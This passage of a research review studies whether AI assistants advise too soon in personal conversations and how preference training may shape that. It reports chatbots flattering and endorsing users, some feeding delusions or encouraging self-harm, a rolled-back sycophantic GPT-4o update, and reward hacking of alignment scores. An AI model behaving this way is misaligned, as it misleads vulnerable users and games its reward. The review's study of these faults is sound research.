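Tutors also have to decide when to step in, and their timing is easier to measure. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built INT-BENCH, a test in which one language model plays a student and another plays a teacher. The student first solves a problem alone. The teacher then reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and, after each piece, either waits or sends the one message it is allowed. The timing score is the fraction of the reasoning the teacher has read when it sends the message, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end.

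Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, four teacher models stepped in 90% of the time, after reading an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary did not change the overall pattern.

Teo and colleagues also had 25 people play the teacher on a set of 30 brain teasers.

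| Brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning read first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been wrong (estimate) | about 83% | nearly 100% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |

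The estimates in the fourth row follow from the other published rates, and they make the models' performance look less poor. The student would have failed 24 of the 30 puzzles, and people did not intervene in roughly one in six of those failures. On the full set of problems, 25.5% of the models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the opposite.

The models intervened more selectively when they had more information. Given the full reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they intervened only 54% of the time, and just 1.2% of their interventions spoiled a correct answer. Some of that improvement must come from having the result, which no helper has in advance.

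The interventions did not reliably help the student with related new problems. But the student was a language model, so this is weak evidence about how people learn. The teacher also couldn't ask a question and use the reply, so INT-BENCH measures willingness to wait, which is only part of good timing.

Researchers could adapt the method to personal troubles by writing out the exam user's whole story, including the sister who once failed the same exam, and revealing it to the assistant one sentence at a time. The score would be the share of the story the assistant had read when it first gave advice. Unlike the first-advice turn, this score would account for how much the user had already explained.

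### When a reflection becomes flattery

An assistant that never advises too soon can still fail by agreeing with everything. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes, six of which covered sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. One was the "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show that it has understood. On average, 36.3% of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs contained a reflective summary.

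MI manuals give counsellors credit for the same act. The conflict is partly about labels, because the study had no comparison group of ordinary conversations, so it can't show that reflections contributed to anyone's delusions. The figure may also be much too high. In a check of 20 messages, the model labelled nine as containing reflective summaries, but most human raters agreed on only three of those. If that pattern held overall, the true share would be nearer 12%, though nine messages are too few to be confident.

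But the same sentence pattern can be used in very different ways. In one log, a user describes a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot replies that they have "essentially outlined a system" that stores magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. A MITI rater could reasonably call this a reflection, but it repeats a claim about physics as if the system would work. Reply B's reflection, that telling the parents feels worse than the result, is about the user's feelings. The user knows those better than anyone and can easily correct a wrong guess.

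What a chatbot says after reflecting a user's idea also matters. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased and extended a user's idea, then called the user unique and said the idea had grand implications. A counsellor would more often follow a reflection with silence or a question, giving the client a chance to disagree.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between soothing a person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who or what is to blame. In 8,930 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts, soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04). An assistant can therefore comfort someone without taking their side. For example, if the exam user adds, "My parents only care about my results," the assistant can comfort them without agreeing that this is true of their parents.

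| Reply | Likely MITI label | Endorses the user's view? |
|---|---|---|
| "You feel as if nothing else about you counts with them." | complex reflection | no |
| "So they only care about your results." | simple reflection | possibly |
| "You've seen through them. They only care about your results." | simple reflection, perhaps also affirming | yes |

The last reply could score highest on the MITI, although the assistant has heard only one side and can't tell whether the parents are really like that. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is sometimes right, for example when someone has clearly been treated unfairly.

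Users may not notice when a reply contains endorsement. When Chi and colleagues asked 94 members of the public to rate replies, by majority vote they identified only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both found. Replies written like a friend's contained more endorsement than replies written like a therapist's, but the public found them about equally helpful. The trained raters agreed only modestly with each other on endorsement (kappa = 0.40).

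### The Social Sycophancy Scale

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for conversations that have no correct answer. People read a conversation and rate eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Part | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | It supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions |
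| Obsequiousness | It flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | It was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user |

The researchers developed the scale with 877 participants in three studies. In the last two studies, chatbots instructed to agree and flatter averaged 4.09 and 3.94, while those instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70 and 2.92. Three language models also distinguished the two kinds easily. These were extreme cases, so the scale may be worse at detecting the milder sycophancy of an ordinary assistant.

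Readers who saw more uncritical agreement also tended to see more empathy (r = 0.34 in both studies). Obsequiousness had no clear link with perceived empathy and was associated with lower trust. People seem to dislike obvious flattery but may mistake agreement for understanding, which is a good reason to use the sycophancy scale alongside an alliance questionnaire. If users report strong agreement on goals while independent readers report a lot of uncritical agreement, the assistant may only be adopting whatever goal the user brings, which Cadena and colleagues worry about as "goal mirroring". Independent readers should provide the sycophancy ratings, because Rehani and colleagues tested the scale only on people reading someone else's conversation, and users may not notice flattery aimed at them.

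The scale's scores could be misleading for short exchanges. Reply B doesn't disagree with the exam user or question any assumption, so it might get 5, 5 and a neutral 3 on the agreement statements. Its average would be 4.33, about the same as the flattering chatbots' 4.46 and 4.20, even though the user's message contained nothing to disagree with. Researchers could avoid this by including messages with a clear mistake and comparing how different assistants respond to them.

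A low sycophancy score doesn't rule out premature advice either, since reply A gives it without flattery. The score also doesn't show that a reply was useful. When Ariel and Laban had people rate 80 replies for both faults, 28 were sycophantic and six failed the deletion test, but only three had both faults.

### Four messages, four ways to score

Before scoring a reply, a rater has to decide what the user wanted, and models' replies barely reflect this. Researchers could ask users what they want at the start of a conversation and again at the end, because their answer may change. In the exam example, it is unclear what the user wanted.

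| Situation | When advice should start | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes, "Help me pass next time. What should I do first?" | at once | vague comfort, or questions that delay the answer |
| The user writes, "I failed again. I don't want advice, I just need to vent." | only if the user later asks | any suggestion, and taking sides |
| The user writes, "I failed my licensing exam again. I can't face telling my parents." | after an answer that could change it | a list of tips, or a list of questions |
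| The user says they are planning to kill themselves tonight | at once | anything that delays getting help |

A user who explicitly asks for an answer has given permission for advice, so a first-advice turn of 1 should carry no penalty. Raters should judge the advice itself, using something like the deletion test, and check whether the reply mentions any fact that would defeat the plan. For example, a six-week timetable is useless if candidates have to wait six months before retaking the exam. Ariel and Laban found that GPT-4o-mini failed 52.3% of scenarios that contained such an obstacle but no distress, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini failed none. The assistant can still ask which part of the exam went badly, as long as the same reply gives the user something to start with.

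When a user wants to vent, even good advice counts as a fault. In Ariel and Laban's test, problem-solving crowded out support in 8.2% of leading models' replies to users who wanted only empathy. This happened in two of 35 scenarios for GPT-5.4 and eight for DeepSeek-V3. The 8.2% rate is far below the rate of advice in the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, partly because a sympathetic reply with one tip at the end could pass Ariel and Laban's test. A fair score would report both whether a reply made any suggestions and whether they replaced support. It would also check for endorsement, which Chi and colleagues found more often in replies to venting posts than to requests for advice, and would withhold full marks from a reply that offers no tips but calls the user's parents cruel.

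Reply B is a good answer to the ambiguous message. So is "Do you want to talk about your parents, or about the next attempt?", which offers the user a choice they may not have known they had. Feng's sequence of comfort, questions and advice suits this case best. Raters need to see at least the next two turns to judge whether the assistant used what it learned. If the user answers, "Just tell me what to do", the request is now explicit, and raters should count further exploration as delay.

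In an emergency, several of the usual scores penalize appropriate responses. "Call this number now" would probably count as persuading under the MITI, and the Cognitive Atrophy index counts any mention of suicide as a risk. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%. The model rater also labeled chatbots as encouraging or assisting self-harm in 9.9% of cases, though human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages they checked for that label.

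Safety needs a separate pass-or-fail mark, so that a high score for warmth can't offset a failure. To pass, the assistant should ask about immediate danger and direct the user to emergency services or a crisis line. A reply that only reflects the user's despair should fail, even if it does so perfectly.

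## Does preference-based training reward quick fixes?

After a language model's initial training, developers adjust it towards replies that people like. They show raters two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 offered far more solutions than human therapists and suspected that this training was the reason, but they did not test the idea. It is plausible because a rater can see at once that a list of tips is useful, while a question becomes useful only after the user answers it.

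### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a three-part system. Developers collect preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the assistant to get higher rewards without moving too far from the starting model.

Suppose 100 raters see the exam user's message with reply A (sympathy and five tips) and reply B (a reflection and a question), and 60 of them prefer A. These numbers are invented. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) or r(B), and the usual way to turn scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

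P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. To give 60%, A's score must be higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2.41 and 2.00 give the same percentage as 0.41 and 0.

Now suppose the raters see how the conversation continues before they choose. After reply A, the user writes, "Thanks, but I already have a tutor, and I still can't ring them." After reply B, the user mentions a sister who once failed the same exam, and the assistant suggests telling her first. If only 35% of raters now prefer A, the gap becomes ln(0.35 / 0.65), or −0.62, so the question now gets the higher reward even though neither reply has changed.

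In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this problem has an exact solution. The new odds of giving A instead of B are the old odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β sets the size of the penalty. The table assumes that the model can give only these two replies and starts out equally likely to give either.

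| What raters see | Prefer reply A | Reward gap | Reply A after training, β = 0.5 | Reply A after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two replies | 60% | +0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| The two replies and the next turn | 35% | −0.62 | 22% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the assistant would almost never ask the question, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred it. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but the formula shows how raters' slight preference for tips could become a strong habit in the assistant.

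Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats the change in the assistant's own probabilities as the reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the assistant to make the winning reply in each pair more likely relative to the losing one. If training makes A 58 times as likely relative to B as it was before, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 58, which is again 0.41. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but with either method the assistant can't learn from a later turn that didn't affect anyone's choice.

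### Questions in the preference data

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that preference training affects how models establish shared understanding with users. The paper counts three "grounding acts": clarifications, which check what someone meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more information; and acknowledgements such as "I see", which signal understanding. It counts acknowledgements only when they make up the whole message.

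One study took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support between crowd workers, English lessons in a chatroom, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. GPT-3.5 then wrote a replacement for each of the helper's, teacher's or persuader's turns, given the real conversation up to that point. In the emotional support conversations, human helpers asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. In the English lessons, the rates were almost the same, at 12.0% for human teachers and 11.6% for GPT-3.5.

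To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example replies, and then with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They saved ten versions during each stage and tested them on the emotional support conversations only. SFT had no clear effect, but during DPO the model agreed less and less with the human helpers about when to use each act. The correlation between the amount of DPO and this agreement averaged −0.79 across the three acts.

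That correlation concerns agreement on timing, and the number of grounding acts did not fall overall.

| Share of turns | Human helpers | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

After DPO, the model asked a fifth fewer follow-up questions but gave many more acknowledgements, often where a human helper would have done something else. The drop in questions matters most for premature advice, because acknowledgements like "I see" don't elicit the facts that would improve the advice. Shaikh and colleagues did not count how often the model gave advice.

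The experiment's statistical tests overstate the evidence because they treat ten successive versions of one model as independent. DPO also began from the SFT version with the highest agreement, which was probably partly due to luck, so some decline was likely anyway. But Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real people's preferences. With DPO, grounding acts became 12.1% less frequent and agreement fell by 42.5%. With PPO, an algorithm often used for RLHF, the falls were 7.0% and 39.0%.

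The training data may explain part of this. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. When only one of the two replies contained a question, that reply was therefore preferred at most 43% of the time. This bias is mild, but in the formula above, a 43% share at β = 0.1 would cut questions from half of replies to about 5%. Mistral's follow-up questions fell much less, which suggests that real training can stop well short of the theoretical limit.

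The labels in UltraFeedback are also synthetic, so they record a model's preferences rather than a person's. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used preference collections, including UltraFeedback, mainly cover topics such as programming and storytelling. A question is often a poor reply to a clear request for code. A model could learn from such requests to answer without asking questions, and then do the same when someone says they can't face their parents.

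Shaikh and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no training. They prompted GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings. Its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, far above the human rate, but the prompt did less to improve their timing. The model's agreement with humans on when to ask them rose only from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26, while two humans doing the same task reached 0.36.

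### The pull towards reassurance

Nobody appears to have repeated this training experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence is about tone. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies to Reddit posts by whether they soothe or challenge the person and whether they support the person's own judgment. A "Healer" reply soothes the person and supports their judgment, while a "Technician" reply gives neutral, practical help.

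The developers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, released a version from each stage of its training. The share of Healer replies was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final version. Most of the increase came during SFT, when the model learned to imitate example replies, before any preference training. Kumar and colleagues warn that comparing released versions can't isolate the effect of one training method. They also tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose replies were Healer 91.3% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 46.2% for human replies that Reddit users had upvoted.

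A shift towards reassurance could occur even if training rewards quick fixes, because a soothing reply can still contain five tips. A model rater could well classify reply A as a Healer reply because of its sympathetic first line. If raters like both a warm opening and a list that looks useful, training on their preferences would produce something very like reply A. Testing this would require measuring tone and advice in the same training run.

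Raters might not prefer reply A. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) reports that users complained about a chatbot putting solutions ahead of emotions and wanted it to acknowledge their feelings before suggesting anything. If raters felt the same way, they would choose B on first reading, and the invented figure of 60% would be wrong. A developer could check this fairly easily by counting how often raters choose the advice in pairs like this one.

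Warmth has its own risk, because raters may reward agreement along with it. Chi and colleagues found that members of the public often miss endorsement, and people can't mark down what they don't notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said the cause was probably a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite OpenAI's rollbacks as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare edge case. The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can make a model more agreeable, but it isn't direct evidence about the timing of advice.

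### Testing the conjecture

Chiu and colleagues' explanation remains a conjecture because they compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides preference training. An easy first test would be to give the released versions of Olmo-3-7B the same personal messages and record the share of first replies that contain a recommendation. A jump in that share after DPO would support their suspicion, while a jump after SFT would point to the example replies instead.

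A proper experiment would train several copies of one model on the same pairs of replies, changing only the labels. One copy would learn from raters who saw only the two replies, and another from raters who also saw the next turn. A third would get random labels, to show how much the extra training changes the model regardless of the raters' preferences. The paired replies should be about the same length, since preference training tends to make replies longer, and longer replies have more room for tips.

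Researchers would then let people talk to each copy and record the turn in which it first gives advice and how much it inquires before then. They would need several training runs for each kind of label. If the copy trained on immediate choices gave advice sooner than both other copies, the labels would be at least part of the cause.

### Labels that wait for the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested preference labels that were based on one further turn of conversation. They suspected that raters favour complete but presumptuous answers because it is hard to judge a clarifying question before anyone has answered it.

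The experiments used short factual questions with more than one possible meaning, such as questions about "football". A model proposes several clarifying questions. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer them, and the model then gives each user a final answer. The preferred clarifying question is the one that led to the right answer for the most users. In a second version, the model can also answer directly, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

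| Training for models that always ask | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, labels from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, labels that look one turn ahead | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on later turns in the conversation raised F1, which measures how well the final answers match what the users wanted, by 4 to 6 points over ordinary labels. But when the models could choose between asking and answering, they asked a little over half the time and scored only 24 to 29, which suggests that deciding whether to ask is harder than asking a good question.

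The exam user's message has no list of correct answers, so a person would have to judge the later turn. The simulated users also knew exactly what they meant and never lost patience, whereas the exam user may not know what they want and may leave if the first reply is a question.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method that rewards questions for improving the final reply. GPT-4 is given a profile of a simulated user and writes an ideal reply for that person. The model being trained doesn't get the profile, so it has to ask questions. The method rewards its questions if the user's answers make the ideal reply more probable. After two rounds of training, the model's final replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

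This reward may explain why the model asked a depressed and overworked PhD student about hobbies when Jo and colleagues tested it. The training profiles included details such as a love of vintage jazz or cooking, and GPT-4 wrote the ideal replies with those details in mind, so a question about hobbies would often have earned a reward. Andukuri and colleagues also found that a model trained only on questions got worse at answering, so they had to train it on final replies as well.

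Later methods include *TO-GATE* (2025), which applies DPO to whole simulated conversations, and *SpeakRL* (2025), which rewards clarifying behaviour directly. Rewarding questions directly is risky because an assistant could earn the reward by asking routine ones and ignoring the answers.

Anderson and colleagues want training to account for much longer-term outcomes, and suggest three methods. The least demanding is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as comforting people without endorsing their account of events. A more demanding method is to train a model to predict from the start of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their results, such as how much people later regret what they did. Their position paper doesn't test these ideas. Long delays also make it hard to know which reply contributed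 to an outcome. If the exam user tells their parents three weeks and 20 messages later, any of those messages might have helped, or none.

Developers can capture some of the difference between what people want now and what helps them later just by changing the question they ask raters. Kumar and colleagues trained a version of Olmo-3-7B to vary its approach with the situation, and had 159 people with experience of giving advice compare its replies with the standard version's. The raters ranked the new version higher 49.5% of the time when asked what the advice seeker would want now, and 56.3% of the time when asked what would help more in the longer term, a difference of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). However, they were only predicting what would help a stranger, and they judged the new version's replies slightly more likely to do harm.

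### Therapists' principles and patients' priorities

Another possible remedy is to change the standard raters use. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) introduces PsyCoPref, a collection of preferences about counselling. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write its seven principles for a good reply. Three favour reply B: helping clients explore their own thoughts, supporting their control over decisions, and recognizing how ready they are to change.

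GPT-4o produced the labels. For each of 26,483 client messages, four language models wrote replies, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. Two therapists checked 200 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 92% of them and the other on 85%. That is good agreement, but the researchers had already removed pairs with close scores.

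PsyCoPref also tests whether ordinary preference training rewards the wrong things in counselling. Three leading general-purpose reward models agreed with PsyCoPref's labels on 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% of test pairs. The first was only slightly better than chance, while the third matched the labels about as often as the therapists did. So general preference data can produce a reward that suits counselling, but not reliably.

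Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on preferences chosen by their own reward model. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's replies to its own in 87% of comparisons, up from 29% before training. When the replies had to be about the same length, the figure was 77%, so some of the advantage came from longer replies. The two therapists also preferred the trained model overall.

In one example, a client describes fears of being poisoned and says that other symptoms suggest something more than anxiety. The trained model acknowledges the distress, asks what those symptoms are, and offers to work on ways to manage the fear. GPT-4o's losing reply also asks about the symptoms, so the training rewarded more than asking a question. Every training example ends after one reply, so the data doesn't show what to do with the client's answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this single-reply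 setting as one where "a client describes symptoms and the LLM provides an immediate suggestion", which is close to a definition of premature problem-solving.

Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years about their priorities, and 62.7% rated empathy as most important. GPT-5 then role-played 150 of these people, based on their survey answers, and ranked replies. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on these rankings in several ways.

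| Trained to improve | Win rate on empathy | Win rate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The win rates are averages over comparisons with six other models, so 47.8% doesn't mean that half the replies were unsafe. But the model trained only for empathy was less safe than it could have been.

Training for several aims at once uses a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose reply A scores 0.4 higher than reply B on warmth but 1.0 lower on helping the user explore the problem. With equal weights, the combined difference is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1.0, or −0.3, so training favours B. A developer could add a reward for asking before advising to this sum, but each extra aim weakens the effect of the others. When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained for six aims, the model's safety win rate was 52.3%, not significantly above the untrained model's 46.8%.

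The weights should vary by message, since someone who writes "help me pass next time" wants the tips. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that adapts its scoring rules to the context. When people compared replies from this method and two other methods, they chose this method's replies in 51.5% of judgments, excluding ties, and the others' in 23.9% and 24.6%.

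One of those rivals was *RLVER* (2025), which trains a model using a simulated user's emotions as the reward. Its five-point evaluation scale for "solution crafting" gives the lowest mark to a reply that provides no solutions, so reply B would probably get 1 out of 5. The description of the highest mark allows for leaving out advice when nobody needs it, but a reply must first plan well to get that mark. A developer who used such a scale as a reward for every message would train the assistant to give premature advice.

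### What developers' guidelines ask for

Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave and use them in training. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say the assistant should help people feel heard when they discuss their mental health, and should not change the topic prematurely or pretend to know everything they are going through. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should consider a person's deeper goals and wellbeing as well as the immediate request, ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid flattery.

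Both companies seem to want something closer to reply B than to reply A. Yet in the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, both companies' models usually gave advice in their first reply. This doesn't necessarily breach the guidelines, because neither company's guidelines bar an assistant from listening and advising in the same reply. A developer who wanted an assistant to wait would have to write that into its guidelines, then check that the training rewards didn't favour immediate advice.

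### An alliance score as the reward

One way to teach an assistant to build a working alliance is to train it on alliance scores. Baruch and colleagues did something similar with simulated patients. At each turn, their therapist model wrote several possible replies, and GPT-3.5 scored the conversation that followed from each. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a training pair if the scores differed by at least 0.1.

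After seven rounds of training, the "working alliance" score had risen by 0.39 when each reply was scored after five more simulated turns, but by only 0.07 when it was scored immediately. This supports delayed scoring, but the same GPT-3.5 rater chose the training pairs and graded the result. Half of the reward also came from a satisfaction questionnaire that asks whether the patient learned anything, and a reply offering five tips would probably score higher on that question than one reflecting back what the patient said.

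The real WAI-SR would be a better target, but it could still teach an assistant to give advice too soon. In the earlier example, the imaginary user who likes tips gave reply A an average of 3.75, while the user who dreads the call gave A 2.08 and B 3.08. Suppose the user who likes tips would give B 2.50. If the people who send this message are split evenly between the two kinds, A averages 2.92 and B averages 2.79, so training favours the tips. B averages higher only if fewer than about 44% of users like tips. Asking for the rating at the end of the conversation would be a fairer test of B.

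An assistant could also raise its score without helping the user, for example by claiming to care deeply about them or adopting any goal they mention. A model trained on the average of all 12 statements could improve its score by raising only its ratings on the bond statements.

The problem gets worse if a model rater replaces the user. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having one model rater choose the best of 64 replies to each message and a second model rater score the same choices. The improvement in quality was only 56% as large by the second rater's scores as by the first's. The rest seems to have come from the first rater's own preferences or errors, and the two raters may share other errors that this test can't detect. In a related result, Zhang and colleagues trained models on fixed preference data and found that the models' win rate rose, then fell as training continued. They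 regard this as a known sign of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

CARE, the model that estimates clients' alliance ratings, would be easy to exploit because it puts too much weight on polite words. An assistant trained on its scores might learn to get users to say thank you.

It would be safer to train on something else and use the alliance score as an independent check. For example, a developer could train an assistant on labels that account for the next turn, then ask real users to fill in the WAI-SR. If their task and goal scores rose and the assistant also asked more useful questions before advising, the improvement would be hard to explain as reward hacking, because the training rewarded neither measure directly.

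## What happens to users' wellbeing?

Even an assistant that asks good questions before giving advice might leave its users no better off. Users' mood right after a conversation, how they feel weeks later, how much they rely on the assistant, and how they get on with other people are all part of wellbeing, and each can change separately. Researchers have found short-lived changes in mood, little lasting effect from a single conversation, and some worrying changes in people's social lives after weeks of use. None of the trials varied how early the assistant gave advice.

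### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of a single advice session, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose to focus on health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

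In eight of the nine conditions, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen topic. Its instructions varied in whether they emphasized safety, called for specific actions, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth condition, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including ones on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a difference of 0.09 is small.

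| Comparison | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against hobby chat | said they followed advice | 75.6% against 59.5% | 10 to 22 points |
| Advice against hobby chat | wellbeing right after | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Advice against hobby chat | wellbeing 2–3 weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalized against other advice | said they followed advice | 77.7% against 73.6% | 0.2 to 8 points |
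| Personalized against other advice | wellbeing 2–3 weeks later | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalized advice against hobby chat | wellbeing 2–3 weeks later | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

People said they acted on the advice, but it gave them no lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies. This result is meaningful because the trial was large enough that the interval for the later score allows for at most a tiny benefit.

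Luettgau and colleagues think both kinds of conversation temporarily improved people's wellbeing. If so, the negative figure right after the conversation means that people who discussed a problem improved less, not that advice made them feel worse than before. Whatever the assistant says, thinking about a failed exam for 20 minutes is less cheering than thinking about gardening.

The trial also had no group that went without an AI conversation, so comparing the two kinds of conversation would not reveal a long-term benefit that both provided equally. However, Luettgau and colleagues report that scores returned roughly to where they started, which makes a large shared benefit unlikely.

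Participants who followed the advice improved more by the follow-up than those who didn't (0.11). But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies (0.17), so the content of the personal advice may not be the reason. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better. Participants who wanted to please the researchers may also have reported both following a suggestion and feeling better.

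An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers counted how many participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. About 6 to 8% did in every group, including the control. This is reassuring about one conversation with a member of the general public, but the trial had an unusual safeguard. A second model checked GPT-4o's messages and replaced any it classified as harmful. Without this check, potentially harmful messages would have reached 22 participants.

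### Advice density without timing

The trial measured advice density in a way that gives little information about premature advice. GPT-4o labelled each of the chatbot's messages as advice or something else, and advice density was the share of messages labelled as advice, so a message with five tips counted the same as a message with one.

Like the MITI's counts, the measure also ignores order, so it can't distinguish asking first from advising first.

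People whose conversations had a higher advice density were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. Luettgau and colleagues warn that density may not be the cause, because they did not randomly assign people to receive more or less advice. Someone eager to act might ask for more suggestions, and a longer list offers more chances to follow at least one. Comparing the eight advice groups doesn't settle the question either, because their randomly assigned instructions barely changed density. Asking for specific actions raised it by only 0.02, and emphasizing safety lowered it by 0.04.

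The control group also received advice, at about 0.4 pieces per exchange in its hobby chats. The trial therefore compared advice about a personal problem with lighter advice about a hobby, and it did not test what happens when an assistant only listens.

The personalization results are the most relevant to whether an assistant should understand a situation before advising. The personalized version of GPT-4o started with the participant's answers to the 16 questions, along with demographic details and questionnaire scores. Advice density was about the same with and without this information, so the small gains probably came from better-fitting advice, or from the impression that the assistant knew the person. In the exam case, a personalized assistant would start with two pages about the user's family and work instead of two facts.

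But the other version could still ask questions during the 20 minutes, which would reduce the difference between the two. Drawing out the facts in conversation may also help the user think in a way that having them in advance doesn't. The gain of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence about asking first, and it only raised advice to the same level as the hobby chat.

### Emotional support against information

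*From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing listening with advising, though it mainly tested whether two AI agents in a group chat give better support than one. Participants recalled something that had made them angry or afraid and discussed it with agents based on GPT-4o for at least five rounds. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the conversation had made them feel better, more able to cope and less negative about the event.

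In the first experiment, with 140 people in the analysis, two agents scored 5.39 and one agent scored 4.83. The third experiment, with 215 people in the analysis, always used two agents but varied what they offered. Emotional support meant care, sympathy and encouragement, while informational support meant facts and advice.

| What the two agents offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No instructions about the type of support | 4.82 |
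| Agent 1 emotional, Agent 2 informational | 5.01 |
| Agent 1 informational, Agent 2 emotional | 4.90 |
| Both emotional | 4.59 |
| Both informational | 4.30 |

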